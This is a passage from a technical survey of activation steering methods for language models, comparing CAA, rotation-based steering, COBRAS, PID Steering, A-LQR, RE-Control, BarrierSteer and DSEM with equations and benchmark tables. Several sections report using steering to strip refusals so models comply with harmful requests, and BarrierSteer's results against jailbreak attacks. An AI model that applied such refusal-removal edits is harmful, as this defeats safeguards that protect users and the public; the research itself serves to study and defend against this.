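The setting α chooses the target t: the positive mean at 1, the negative mean at −1 and the midpoint at 0.

In the first section's example, the average for true answers was (1, 3, 0) and the direction was (0, 0.8, −0.6). With α = 1, the activation (2, −1, 1) moves 3.8 units along this direction, to (2, 2.04, −1.28). An activation already at the average for true answers doesn't move, whereas CAA pushed it to (1, 7, −3). Applying the rule a second time has no effect.

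Along a single direction, CAA, optimal transport and target-value steering are all straight-line maps with different slopes. Suppose the negatives have mean 0 and standard deviation 2 along u, and the positives have mean 2 and standard deviation 1.

| Rule | New position | From −2 | From 0 | From 4 | Spread of steered negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | a + 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
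| Optimal transport | 0.5a + 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Target value | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Only the transport map reproduces the spread of the positive examples. Setting a target value removes all variation along the direction, including variation unrelated to the behaviour.

Ogasawara and colleagues found that setting a target worked about as well as pushing when they steered one trait at a time in Llama 2 7B Chat, though pushing reached higher scores on a few traits. Targets worked better when they steered two correlated traits at once, because two pushes along nearly the same direction add up or cancel, while a target fixes the final position. They scored each trait by the average difference in logits between the matching answer and the other one. Across ten combinations of correlated traits, moving the first trait from −1 to 1 changed its score by 3.2 points with targets and 1.6 with pushes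 when the second trait was at −1, and by 3.0 and 1.8 when the second was at 1. With targets, however, the order of the two edits matters, because the second partly undoes the first. Ogasawara and colleagues remove this dependence by changing to coordinates in which each trait has its own axis.

### Turning an activation without changing its length

Instead of adding a vector, a method can turn the activation around the origin and keep its length the same. Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, do this with a linear probe and a small neural network. The probe has no bias term, so its boundary passes through the origin. If it classifies an activation as negative, the method reflects the activation across the boundary:

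$$\dot a = a - \frac{2\,(\theta \cdot a)}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta$$

where θ is the probe's weight vector. The neural network then predicts an angle $\gamma_1$, and the method turns the original activation by that angle towards its reflection:

$$\tilde a = \frac{a\,\sin(\gamma_2 - \gamma_1) + \dot a\,\sin \gamma_1}{\sin \gamma_2}$$

where $\gamma_2$ is the angle between the activation and its reflection. Activations that the probe classifies as positive stay as they are.

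If θ = (0, 1) and a = (4, −3), which has length 5, the reflection is (4, 3), 74 degrees away. If the network predicts a rotation of 50 degrees, the activation lands at (4.87, 1.14), still with length 5. If it predicts less than 37 degrees, the activation doesn't cross the boundary. Training doesn't force it to cross, because the network learns the angle between a negative activation and its positive partner. The method also assumes that this partner lies in the plane spanned by the activation and its reflection, a strong assumption in 4,096 dimensions.

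One of Pham and Nguyen's experiments gives direct evidence on whether classification is a good guide to steering. They removed the angle prediction, so every negative activation moved to its mirror image on the positive side. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA questions with one correct choice.

| Model | Unsteered | Reflection only | Reflection and angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 29.6 | 30.1 | 51.8 |
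| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 36.4 | 35.9 | 52.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 54.3 | 53.8 | 55.0 |

Reflection reverses the probe's classification of every activation it moves, but it hardly changed accuracy. For the two Llama models, the improvement in accuracy depended on how far the activations were rotated. For Mistral, even the full method's gain was smaller than its standard error of about 2.5 points.

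Spherical Steering, which You, Deng and Chen published in 2026, needs no neural network. As Dalili and colleagues describe it, the method scales the mean difference to length one, giving a direction μ, and turns each activation part of the way towards it. If x is the activation scaled to length one and θ is now the angle between x and μ, the result is

$$\tilde x = \frac{\sin\big((1-\rho)\theta\big)\,x + \sin(\rho\theta)\,\mu}{\sin\theta}$$

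The method then restores the original length. The fraction ρ depends on whether the activation is closer to μ or to its opposite, −μ. *Steering Geometry* (2026) adds that the activation turns only when it is sufficiently closer to −μ than to μ. The direction is the gradient of a log-density ratio if the positives cluster around μ and the negatives spread evenly over the sphere.

That model can be badly wrong about where positive activations lie, because μ comes from the difference between the two class means, not from the positive mean. Suppose the positive mean is (10, 1) and the negative mean is (10, −1), so that μ = (0, 1). Starting from the negative mean, the positive mean is 11 degrees away and μ is 96 degrees away. A small turn towards μ brings the activation closer to the positive mean, but a full turn takes it to (0, 10.05), which removes the first coordinate of 10 that both means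 share.

*Angular Steering* (2025) also rotates activations, but within one two-dimensional plane that the experimenter fixes in advance.

### What the measured lengths support

The usual argument for rotation is that activations at a given layer have similar lengths, so a steered activation should too. Dalili and colleagues measured last-token activations for 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. From the fourth layer onwards, the standard deviation of the length was at most 8.5 per cent of the mean in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across eight models, the highest value was 14.6 per cent, in GPT-OSS-20B. In some models, lengths varied more in the first three layers, with a standard deviation of up to 16.5 per cent of the mean in Falcon-7B.

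These measurements justify treating activations roughly as points on a sphere, but they don't show that changing an activation's length does harm. Ordinary steering also doesn't always change the length much. A push at right angles to an activation has to be 42 per cent as long as the activation to lengthen it by 8.5 per cent, so the argument matters mainly for strong steering or for pushes along the activation itself.

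ITI adds a fixed vector to selected attention heads. When Pham and Nguyen raised its strength from 15 to 50, Llama 3's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17 to 4,303, compared with 12.0 for both the unsteered model and Householder pseudo-rotation. But stronger ITI also moves activations further, so the damage can't be attributed to the change in their length alone. The rotation changed perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent, so it probably barely altered the activations for most of this text, perhaps because the probe classified the tokens as positive or the network predicted small angles.

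Two other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of length. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) compared a rotation with a matched additive update and found that the rotation defended better against harmful prompts. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated changes of angle from changes of length in seven language models. The angle carried most of the information about concepts, which favours rotation, but length still affected the stability of steering and the output. They recommend setting the two separately instead of fixing the length by default.

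Adding a vector to an activation and then rescaling the result to the activation's original length is a rotation in the plane of the activation and the vector. Any additive method with this rescaling can therefore serve as a control for a rotation method. If rescaled CAA performed as well as a rotation method at the same angle, the rotation method's choice of direction would have given no advantage over CAA's.

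### Learned flows

Neural networks can learn displacements that no linear map or single rotation can express. According to Zhao and colleagues, TruthFlow (Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates a separate steering vector for each activation using a flow model, a network trained to transform samples from one distribution into samples from another.

*UniSteer* (2026) conditions such a model on a written description of the target. During training, it takes a recorded activation a and a random starting point $a_0$, and picks a point $a_t = (1-t)\,a_0 + t\,a$ on the straight line between them. The network learns to predict the velocity along that line:

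$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(a_t, t, c, \ell, i) - (a - a_0) \big\|^2$$

The network's inputs are the point, the time t, the description c, the layer ℓ and the token position i. If the starting point is (0, 0) and the activation is (4, 2), the halfway point is (2, 1) and the correct velocity is (4, 2). Many activations pass through each region during training, so the network learns their average velocity there.

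Following the learned velocities from t = 0 to t = 1 turns random noise into an activation that fits the description, and following them backwards turns an observed activation into noise. Going backwards under one description and then forwards under another would edit the activation. Here t measures progress from noise to activation, whereas in ODESteer it measures steering strength.

A text-conditioned model could cover many behaviours without new contrastive data for each. It assumes less about the shape of the distributions than MiMiC does, but it depends on the network learning those distributions well. Zhao and colleagues, who propose a rival method, object that neural approaches need extra training, are sensitive to their settings and often generalise poorly. Neural approaches can also be slow, as TruthFlow was in the earlier speed test.

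### COBRAS and the Schrödinger bridge

Dalili and colleagues proposed COBRAS (Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering) in July 2026. The method treats activations as points on a sphere and takes its steering field from a problem in physics. It had the best main score in nearly all of their own comparisons.

Imagine a crowd of particles wandering at random over the sphere. At first they are spread out like the negative activations. Some time later they are spread out like the positive ones, which random wandering would almost never produce. A Schrödinger bridge is the likeliest explanation of how they got there. Of all the sets of paths that fit both observations, it departs least from random wandering:

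$$P^\star = \arg\min_P \; \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_0 = p_-,\; P_1 = p_+$$

Q is the random wandering, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P departs from it.

The solution involves two functions called potentials, ψ and φ. Roughly, ψ is high where a randomly moving particle is likely to finish among the positives, and φ is high where a particle that started among the negatives is likely to be. A smooth flow that reproduces the bridge moves each particle in the direction in which ψ/φ rises fastest. This direction is again the gradient of a log-ratio, but here it follows from the bridge problem rather than being assumed.

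### Fitting the bridge to recorded activations

With a finite set of examples, the bridge becomes a table. Each row is a negative activation, each column a positive one, and each entry says how much of the negative's mass travels to that positive. The table starts from reference weights that favour short journeys:

$$\hat Q_{ji} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{d(h_j^-, h_i^+)^2}{2\varepsilon}\right)$$

where d is the angle between the two activations and ε controls how heavily distance counts. Every row must have the same total, and so must every column.

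Sinkhorn's algorithm meets these conditions by rescaling the rows and columns in turn. Suppose there are two negatives and two positives, with reference weights of 0.4 and 0.1 in the first row and 0.3 and 0.2 in the second. Both negatives lie closer to the first positive. The rows already add up to 0.5, but the columns add up to 0.7 and 0.3. Rescaling the columns upsets the rows, rescaling the rows upsets the columns slightly, and the corrections shrink until the table settles at

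$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.31 & 0.19 \\ 0.19 & 0.31 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rescaling stops the nearest positive activation from receiving nearly all the weight. The accumulated row and column factors are the discrete potentials, $\hat\varphi_j$ and $\hat\psi_i$. Dalili and colleagues ran five rounds of rescaling, which took 13 milliseconds for 1,311 positive and 1,672 negative activations.

### Pulling towards positives and pushing from negatives

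To steer an activation x, COBRAS compares it with every recorded example:

$$v(x) = \sum_i w_i^+(x)\,\log_x(h_i^+) \;-\; \sum_j w_j^-(x)\,\log_x(h_j^-)$$

The term $\log_x(h)$ is an arrow that starts at x and points along the sphere's surface towards h, with a length equal to the angle between them. The first sum pulls the activation towards positive examples and the second pushes it away from negative ones. The weights in each sum add up to 1. A positive example gets its weight from

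$$w_i^+(x) \;\propto\; K(x, h_i^+) \sum_j \hat\varphi_j\, \hat Q_{ji}\, K(x, h_j^-), \qquad K(x,h) = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x,h)^2}{2b}\right)$$

so it counts for more if it is close to x, or if the bridge links it to negatives that are close to x. The bandwidth b sets how quickly the influence of an example fades with distance.

In the published settings, the kernel value K falls very little with distance. For each class, b is the squared distance from the activation x to that class's farthest example, so K always lies between 0.61 and 1, even for that example. This limits how much the weights can vary from one activation to another, which may explain why using equal weights lowered COBRAS's True×Info score by only 0.7 points in an ablation on Llama 3.1 8B.

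For examples within about 30 degrees of x, the arrow $\log_x(h)$ is almost the same as h with the part along x removed. If the examples also have equal weights, the difference between the two averages is close to the mean difference with the part along x removed, which is the direction that Spherical Steering uses. COBRAS then starts in nearly the same direction as a much simpler method, so any large difference in results would have to come from how far it moves the activation or from later changes of direction.

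### How far COBRAS moves an activation

COBRAS takes K equal steps along the sphere, recomputing v before each one, and restores the activation's original length at the end. A step through an angle Δ gives

$$x_{k+1} = \cos(\Delta)\,x_k + \sin(\Delta)\,\frac{v(x_k)}{\|v(x_k)\|}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{T}{K}\; s(x_0)\; g\; \theta_0$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the initial angle between the activation and μ, which is the mean difference scaled to length one. The gate g weakens steering on prompts unlike the contrastive data. T is a fraction of an angle, so a typical value of 0.65 can't be compared with ODESteer's 4 to 6 on the same model.

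The alignment coefficient s weakens steering on activations that already point towards the wanted behaviour:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2\kappa \cos(x,\mu)}}$$

Dalili and colleagues set κ to 20, which makes s very sensitive. The table shows the total turn with T = 0.65 and the gate fully open.

| Cosine with μ | s | Total turn |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.88 | 53° |
| 0 | 0.50 | 29° |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 7° |

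The first and last activations differ by less than 6 degrees in their angle to μ, but one turns about eight times as far as the other. COBRAS therefore adapts the strength far more sharply than the direction. ODESteer would move both activations by the same distance, so a comparison between the two methods tests changes in strength and direction together. COBRAS computes the coefficient once for each token, before the first step, so the coefficient doesn't fall as the activation approaches μ.

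### What the limit theorem proves

Dalili and colleagues' proof that COBRAS's field becomes a density-ratio gradient concerns the limit of very large ε. As ε grows, distance counts for less and less in the reference weights, until the bridge no longer favours any pairing over another. The field then approaches

$$b\,\nabla \log \frac{\hat p_+(x)}{\hat p_-(x)}$$

where each $\hat p$ is a kernel density estimate, the average of K over one class's examples. The difference between the two fields shrinks at least in proportion to 1/ε. The theorem links COBRAS to the density-ratio methods, but it describes a version of COBRAS in which the bridge has no influence.

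Nobody runs that version, and Dalili and colleagues set ε to the median squared distance between an activation and its fifth-nearest neighbour, which makes the distances between activations matter a great deal. Their proof bounds the gap between the fields by $2\pi(e^{c}-1)$, where c is the largest squared distance between a negative and a positive activation, divided by 2ε. Neither field can be longer than 2π, so the bound is informative only if the largest distance between a negative and a positive activation is less than about 1.5 times the typical distance to a fifth-nearest neighbour. The theorem also assumes one fixed bandwidth, while the code computes a new one for each class at every step.

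Each weight contains a sum that changes with the activation, but Dalili and colleagues hold that sum constant when they differentiate, which drops two terms. As a result, away from the limit, the field isn't the gradient of the log-ratio it comes from. Following the field may therefore not raise the ratio, so the barrier-function argument for ODESteer doesn't apply here.

The exact bridge carries the negative distribution onto the positive one, but COBRAS doesn't inherit this property either, because the bridge's velocity changes over time, whereas COBRAS uses a time-independent field and sets the speed by a separate rule. Dalili and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't show that the practical method is optimal.

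### The cost of comparing with every example

COBRAS must keep all the contrastive activations in memory while the model runs. In the speed test on Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for 2,983 examples took up about 49 megabytes, compared with 16 kilobytes for a single CAA vector. With ten steps per token, COBRAS increased the time per decoding step by 32 per cent, from 62.5 to 82.7 milliseconds for a batch of ten prompts. ODESteer slowed the same model by 7 per cent, though Zhao and colleagues measured this on a different setup.

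| Version of COBRAS | Steps | Slowdown | True×Info |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 10 | 32% | 67.5 |
| A quarter of the examples | 10 | 30% | 66.5 |
| A quarter of the examples | 2 | 7% | 65.7 |
| The 64 nearest examples in each class | 10 | 22% | 61.6 |

Most of the time saved comes from taking fewer steps. Using a quarter of the examples barely changes the speed by itself, but combining it with two steps cuts the slowdown to 7 per cent and lowers accuracy by 1.8 points. Keeping only the nearest examples loses more accuracy and saves less time.

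Fitting can run out of memory on large datasets, because the table has an entry for every pair of examples. Fitting took 9.6 seconds with 60,000 examples in each class. With 100,000, the distances alone filled 37 gibibytes, and the fit ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

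## Corrections made across layers and tokens

"Multi-step" steering can mean three procedures. ODESteer and COBRAS move the activation in several small steps within one layer for one token. Other methods edit the activation at successive layers, so the model's own computation runs between edits. Others change the edit from token to token as the model generates text.

These procedures differ in the information a correction can use. Within one layer, the new direction depends only on the current activation. Between layers, a correction can take into account how the model processed the previous edit, and between tokens it can take into account the text so far. Some of the methods below use less of this information than their descriptions suggest.

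### PID Steering and the gap that remains

A proportional controller measures how far a system is from its target and applies a correction proportional to that error. A heater that works this way never quite warms a cold room to the set temperature, because at that temperature the error would be zero and the heater would be off. The remaining gap is called the steady-state error.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a model's layers, treating depth as time. The error at layer k is the mean difference $r_k$ between wanted and unwanted activations at that layer, so adding a multiple of $r_k$ at every layer is proportional control. The paper interprets activation addition, directional ablation (which removes the component along $r_k$) and Mean-AcT as forms of proportional control. Mean-AcT adds mean differences but computes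 each layer's vector after applying the edits to earlier layers.

They model the average gap $e_k$ as

$$e_{k+1} = J_k\,(e_k - u_k) + w_k$$

where $u_k$ is the edit, $J_k$ is the layer's average Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) and $w_k$ is a disturbance that collects whatever the average misses, such as differences between prompts. Suppose the gap is a single number, each layer passes on 90 per cent of it and the disturbance adds 1. With an edit of half the current gap, the gap settles at 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8. Even an edit that cancels the whole gap leaves 1 at the next layer.

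PID Steering, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a standard industrial controller, uses

$$u_k = K_p\, r_k + K_i \sum_{j<k} r_j + K_d\,(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

The integral term adds up the gaps at earlier layers, so it still contributes to the correction when the current gap is zero. The table continues the example with a starting gap of 4 and $K_p = 0.5$. The second row also uses $K_i = 0.2$.

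| Gap at layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional only | 4.00 | 2.80 | 2.26 | 1.91 | 1.84 | 1.82 |
| With integral term | 4.00 | 2.80 | 1.54 | −0.29 | −0.86 | −0.01 |

The integral term removes the steady-state error but causes overshoot. The derivative term is meant to reduce the overshoot by weakening the steering while the error is shrinking. Nguyen and colleagues saw this pattern in a randomly initialised network with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5 3B. Most models have far fewer layers than that network, and their layers differ, so the error may not settle before the last layer.

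PID Steering also computes $r_k$ from the contrastive data in advance, rather than measuring errors while the model answers a question. The feedback takes place during fitting, which produces one fixed vector per layer, and these same vectors are used for every new prompt.

Nguyen and colleagues added the integral and derivative terms to Mean-AcT and tested the result for toxicity on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier rated toxic.

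| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.17 | 5.80 |
| CAA | 1.20 | 1.82 |
| Linear-AcT, fitted layer by layer | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| Mean-AcT, fitted layer by layer | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| PID Steering | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Mean-AcT already achieved most of PID Steering's improvement over CAA on Gemma. PID Steering improved the result by a further 0.17 points, less than the spread between runs of either method (0.21). This gain may also reflect stronger steering. With $K_i = 0.05$, a value in the range that worked well, 20 earlier layers with similar gaps would add a term as long as the mean difference.

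They also used the method, again in place of a mean difference, to make models comply with harmful requests. The success rate rose from 90.4 to 92.7 per cent on Qwen2.5 14B and from 74.0 to 79.8 per cent on Gemma 2 27B, gains of about two and six prompts in a test set of about 100. None of the baselines in these tests took several steps within a layer.

### Planning edits with a linear model of the layers

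PID Steering corrects gaps that earlier layers left. If we know how later layers will transform an edit, we can plan for that instead. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) do this with A-LQR in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control engineering.

The method needs a linear model of each layer. If a layer were exactly linear, its Jacobian would be the same for every activation. Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma 2 2B and measured the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the directions that each one amplifies most. For unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. These results support a linear approximation, but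 it is weakest in the middle layers, where single-layer methods usually steer.

The method sets its target using the mean difference. Let $v_k$ be the mean difference at layer k scaled to length one, and $\mu_k$ its length before scaling. The position of an activation $a_k$ along this direction is $v_k \cdot a_k$, and the target position is $\lambda\mu_k$, where λ sets the strength. Because the method measures position from the origin, λ = 1 need not put the target at the positive mean. In the first section's example, the positive mean is at 2.4 along the steering direction, but λ = 1 sets the target at 5.

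A-LQR then chooses the edits $u_k$ that minimise

$$C = \sum_k \left(\delta_k^\top Q_k\, \delta_k + u_k^\top R_k\, u_k\right)$$

where $\delta_k$ is the deviation from the target. The matrix $Q_k$ sets the penalty for missing the target, and $R_k$ sets the penalty for large edits. The solution works backwards from the last layer, starting with $S = Q$ there:

$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1} S_{k+1} J_k, \qquad S_k = Q_k + J_k^\top S_{k+1}(J_k - K_k)$$

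The matrix $S_k$ measures the total penalty that a deviation at layer k will add over all the remaining layers. When the activation is a single number, with J = 0.9 and Q = R = 1, the gain K is 0.45 for the last edit and 0.53 for the one before. The earlier gain is larger because that edit's benefit carries over to more layers. Raising R to 9 cuts the last gain to 0.09.

The computation of the gains takes place once, around the average positive activations. When the model runs, the edit is

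$$u_k = (\lambda\mu_k - v_k \cdot a_k)\; K_k v_k$$

The bracket depends on the current activation, so unlike PID Steering this is real feedback. But $K_k v_k$ is a fixed vector. A-LQR therefore adapts how far it pushes, and which way, but always along the same line at a given layer. (For a single concept, an engineer could also store only this vector for each layer instead of the full matrix $K_k$, whose memory cost Skifstad and colleagues list as a limitation.)

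### A-LQR against ODESteer

Skifstad and colleagues compared A-LQR with ODESteer, ITI, activation addition, Mean-AcT, Linear-AcT and PID Steering. They also built S-PID, a PID controller that measures the actual activation and uses the same target as A-LQR. They tuned every method for both its main score and varied text. The table shows the results on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, in that order.

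| Method | Toxic continuations, % | True×Info |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.16 / 5.14 / 3.26 | 48.6 / 46.2 / 53.2 |
| PID Steering | 0.86 / 0.70 / 3.52 | 58.1 / 58.1 / 53.3 |
| ODESteer | 0.58 / 0.70 / 0.68 | 63.5 / 62.4 / 71.6 |
| S-PID | 0.80 / 0.66 / 0.60 | 58.3 / 63.0 / 61.5 |
| A-LQR | 0.18 / 0.12 / 0.12 | 67.8 / 63.6 / 76.3 |

A-LQR had the best score in every column, although its lead over ODESteer in truthfulness on Llama was within the spread between runs. On Qwen, it beat ODESteer by 4.7 points in True×Info but scored only 71.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where ODESteer scored 78.1 and the unsteered model 78.8. Some of its lead on Qwen may therefore come from stronger steering.

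The truthfulness scores for both PID Steering and Linear-AcT are identical on Gemma and Llama to two decimal places, including the separate truthfulness and informativeness rates and their standard deviations. Two different models would almost never produce such a match, so one set of numbers is probably a copying error and the scores need checking.

The comparison of A-LQR with ODESteer is the most direct one here between edits at successive layers and small steps within one layer, but it doesn't isolate that difference. A-LQR edits every layer, while ODESteer as published edits one, and the two methods get their directions from different estimates. A-LQR is easier to compare with S-PID, because both aim for the same positions and respond to the current activation. A-LQR's lead over S-PID suggests that planning for later layers helps, at least on Gemma and Qwen.

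Another experiment shows that moving activations to a target doesn't guarantee the behaviour. When Skifstad and colleagues used A-LQR on the final token to make Gemma 2 9B comply with harmful requests, refusals fell to zero, but only 14 per cent of the answers complied. The model mostly avoided the request without refusing it. Editing every token position raised compliance to 77 per cent.

### Choosing the layers for each input

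A-LQR edits every layer for every prompt. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) keep the ordinary CAA vectors but choose which layers to edit for each prompt. They test this on Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, using yes/no questions about personality traits. A model with 32 layers has 4,960 possible sets of three layers, few enough to test them all.

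The ranker is a small neural network that takes a compressed embedding of the prompt and scores all 32 layers. It was trained on measurements of how much steering each layer alone raised the probability of the answer that matches the trait. A separate classifier predicts whether that answer is "Yes" or "No". The method then tries steering the top-ranked layer, the top two and so on, up to five, and keeps the number of layers that most raises the predicted answer's probability.

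Steering at three layers chosen by the ranker raised the probability of the matching answer by an average of 26.3 points on Llama and 13.8 on Aya. The best fixed set of three layers, chosen on separate data, raised it by 22.6 and 13.4 points. These averages exclude questions where the unsteered model already gave the matching answer a probability of at least 99 per cent. At full strength, the ranker also beat LayerNavigator, an earlier method that ranks layers once for all inputs, by 10.3 points on Llama and 14.7 on Aya.

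Nelwan and Wicaksono also tested a simpler control, which used one fixed set of three layers for questions with a predicted "Yes" and another for those with a predicted "No". This control matched or beat the ranker in 19 of 24 combinations of model, trait and strength setting when both methods could choose how many layers to use. So most of the benefit came from predicting the answer. Choosing the two sets by exhaustive search took 155 times as many model runs as training the ranker. When both methods used the same number of model runs, the fixed sets won all 12 comparisons on Aya but lost 8 of 12 on Llama.

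The prediction matters because the same edit can help "Yes" questions while hurting "No" questions. On every Llama trait, steering with one fixed ranking of layers raised the matching answer by about 10 to 19 points when that answer was "Yes", but lowered it under the same conditions when the answer was "No". Open-ended requests have no "Yes" or "No" answer to predict, so the gain may not carry over to them. Steering more layers without reducing the strength at each one also increases the total steering strength. When Nelwan and Wicaksono used this fixed ranking to steer five layers, 249 of 2,400 answers changed from right to wrong and 228 from wrong to right. They didn't compare their method with taking several steps within one layer.

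### Following a prediction of the final reward

The methods so far try to bring activations closer to a target. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents RE-Control, which instead trains a value network to predict how good the finished answer will be from the activation partway through the text.

For each training prompt, the experimenter samples several answers, scores them with a reward model and records the last layer's activation at every token. The network learns to predict the reward at the final token and, at each earlier token, to match its own prediction at the next token. This passes information about the reward back from the end of the answer to its beginning.

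When the model generates a token, RE-Control starts with an edit of u = 0 and repeats

$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\,\nabla V(a + u)$$

where V is the value network and η is a small step size. RE-Control is therefore multi-step in two senses: it takes several gradient steps within the last layer, and it computes a new edit for every token. It keeps the steps small and few so that the activation stays near its starting point. This matters because V predicts the reward that follows if the model continues unsteered, and large edits would make that prediction less accurate.

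Kong and colleagues edit only the last layer, so no later layer processes the change and later tokens don't attend to it. Unlike a mid-layer edit, their edit affects the rest of the answer only through the choice of the next token.

The value network also needs much more data than contrastive methods do. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) reports that RE-Control used 349,000 prompts from SHP, a dataset of human preferences. If each prompt had one answer of 100 tokens, the activations alone would take about 290 gigabytes at two bytes per number. CAA needs only hundreds of pairs and a subtraction. But RE-Control doesn't need matched good and bad answers, and it can use any score for a finished answer, including a simple rule about length. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) combines the two approaches by also training the value network on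 preferred and rejected answers.

Kong and colleagues tested RE-Control with Vicuna 7B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and measured a win rate of 75.6 per cent, compared with 64.3 for adding a fixed vector, 66.0 for prompting and 57.6 for the unsteered model. The closest alternative, at 74.6, was a decoding method that scores candidate continuations, but it took 32 hours to generate the test answers, compared with 0.85 hours for RE-Control. Combining RE-Control with prompting raised the win rate to 80.3. ODESteer came later, and Zhao and colleagues included RE-Control among the baselines they compared it with.

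### Steering when a limit is near

RE-Control edits every token, even when the answer needs no correction. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, which steers only when a learned safety limit requires it. BarrierSteer trains a neural network h(a) to be positive on activations from safe answers and negative on those from unsafe ones. Each token gets the label of its whole answer, so the harmless opening words of a dangerous answer count as unsafe. This may help the network recognise unsafe answers early, but it makes the labels noisy.

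The method treats the change from the previous token's activation $a_{t-1}$ to the current one $a_t$ as a velocity. It looks for the velocity u closest to this change that satisfies

$$\nabla h(a_t) \cdot u \ge -\gamma\, h(a_t)$$

and replaces the current activation with $a_{t-1} + u$. This is the modern barrier condition described earlier. With one constraint, the solution needs no search. Writing $d = a_t - a_{t-1}$ and $g = \nabla h(a_t)$,

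$$u = d + \frac{\max\big(0,\; -g \cdot d - \gamma\, h(a_t)\big)}{\|g\|^2}\; g$$

If the change already satisfies the condition, the correction is zero. Suppose instead that h is 0.2, its gradient is (1, 0), the change is (−0.5, 0.3) and γ is 0.01, as in the main experiments. The condition allows the first number to fall by at most 0.002, so u is (−0.002, 0.3). BarrierSteer blocks nearly all the movement towards the limit and leaves the second number unchanged.

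In this example, the correction begins while h is still positive. Tran and colleagues describe the trigger in two ways, as a failure of this condition and as h falling below zero. The second would delay the correction until the activation had crossed the limit. Their guarantee also assumes that activations change smoothly from one token to the next, which is a strong assumption because adjacent tokens can be very different, such as a comma and a name.

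BarrierSteer enforces several limits at once by merging them into a smooth approximation of the lowest h. Tran and colleagues trained one network for each of 14 kinds of harm and tested them on Qwen2 1.5B. A single network cut the rate of harmful answers from 22.8 per cent to 4.7 on average, and all 14 together cut it to 0.9. With linear probes in place of the neural networks, the combined rate was 2.9, so the nonlinear boundaries helped, but linear ones were enough for most of the reduction.

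They also tested nine attacks designed to make a model produce harmful answers. The table gives the average success rate in per cent.

| Model | Unsteered | Activation addition | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 19.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 | 51.3 | 23.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 | 19.1 | 5.4 | 0.7 |

The training data included examples of all nine attacks, though with different harmful requests. An adaptive attack absent from training still succeeded 53 per cent of the time on Gemma, with large variation between runs, and 20 per cent of the time on Ministral. Directional ablation was a better defence on Gemma, where the attack succeeded 32 per cent of the time.

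SaP also treats safety as a limit in activation space, but its limits are linear and it finds each correction by gradient descent, with up to 100 steps per token. It is therefore a multi-step method within one layer. BarrierSteer outperformed it with a single calculated move, which took 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 for SaP. Tran and colleagues didn't include ODESteer in their comparison.

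They also used the same network only to decide when to steer, and then applied activation addition or directional ablation. Both combinations did much worse than the full method, so the gain also depended on the size and direction of each correction, not just on leaving safe tokens alone.

BarrierSteer can't change tokens that the model has already generated. Cheng (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, argues that a detector often flags a problem too late, and proposes going back to correct the tokens that went wrong.

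### Retrieving a vector for each chunk of text

Training a value function or a safety limit takes a large dataset. *Dynamic Steering With Episodic Memory For Large Language Models* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2025) adapts the edit to the text without any training. Its method, DSEM, stores example pairs, such as an informal sentence and its formal rewrite. For each pair, the steering vector at every layer is the activation of the rewrite minus that of the original.

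DSEM stores this vector beside successively longer openings of the rewrite, for example its first 4, 8 and 12 tokens. Before generating each chunk, it looks for stored sentences similar to the new input, by both meaning and shared words. Among these, it finds the openings most like the text written so far and averages their vectors. It then blends the result with a global vector for the whole dataset:

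$$v = (1 - \delta)\, v_{\text{memory}} + \delta\, v_{\text{global}}$$

The weight δ rises when the retrieved sentences seem a less reliable match. The global vector is a principal component of the paired differences that keeps their shared shift. In the published formulas, the global vector has length one but the memory vector is not rescaled, so δ may change the strength of steering as well as its direction.

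With 100 examples and Llama 2 7B, DSEM rewrote 85.0 per cent of sentences about family in a formal style. ICV, which uses only the global vector, did so for 69.4 per cent, and LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, for 34.1 per cent. When the methods rewrote toxic sentences, 15.7 per cent of DSEM's rewrites were still toxic, compared with 17.9 per cent for SaDI, which steers only the most influential parts of the activation. Do and colleagues didn't test a method that takes several steps inside one layer.

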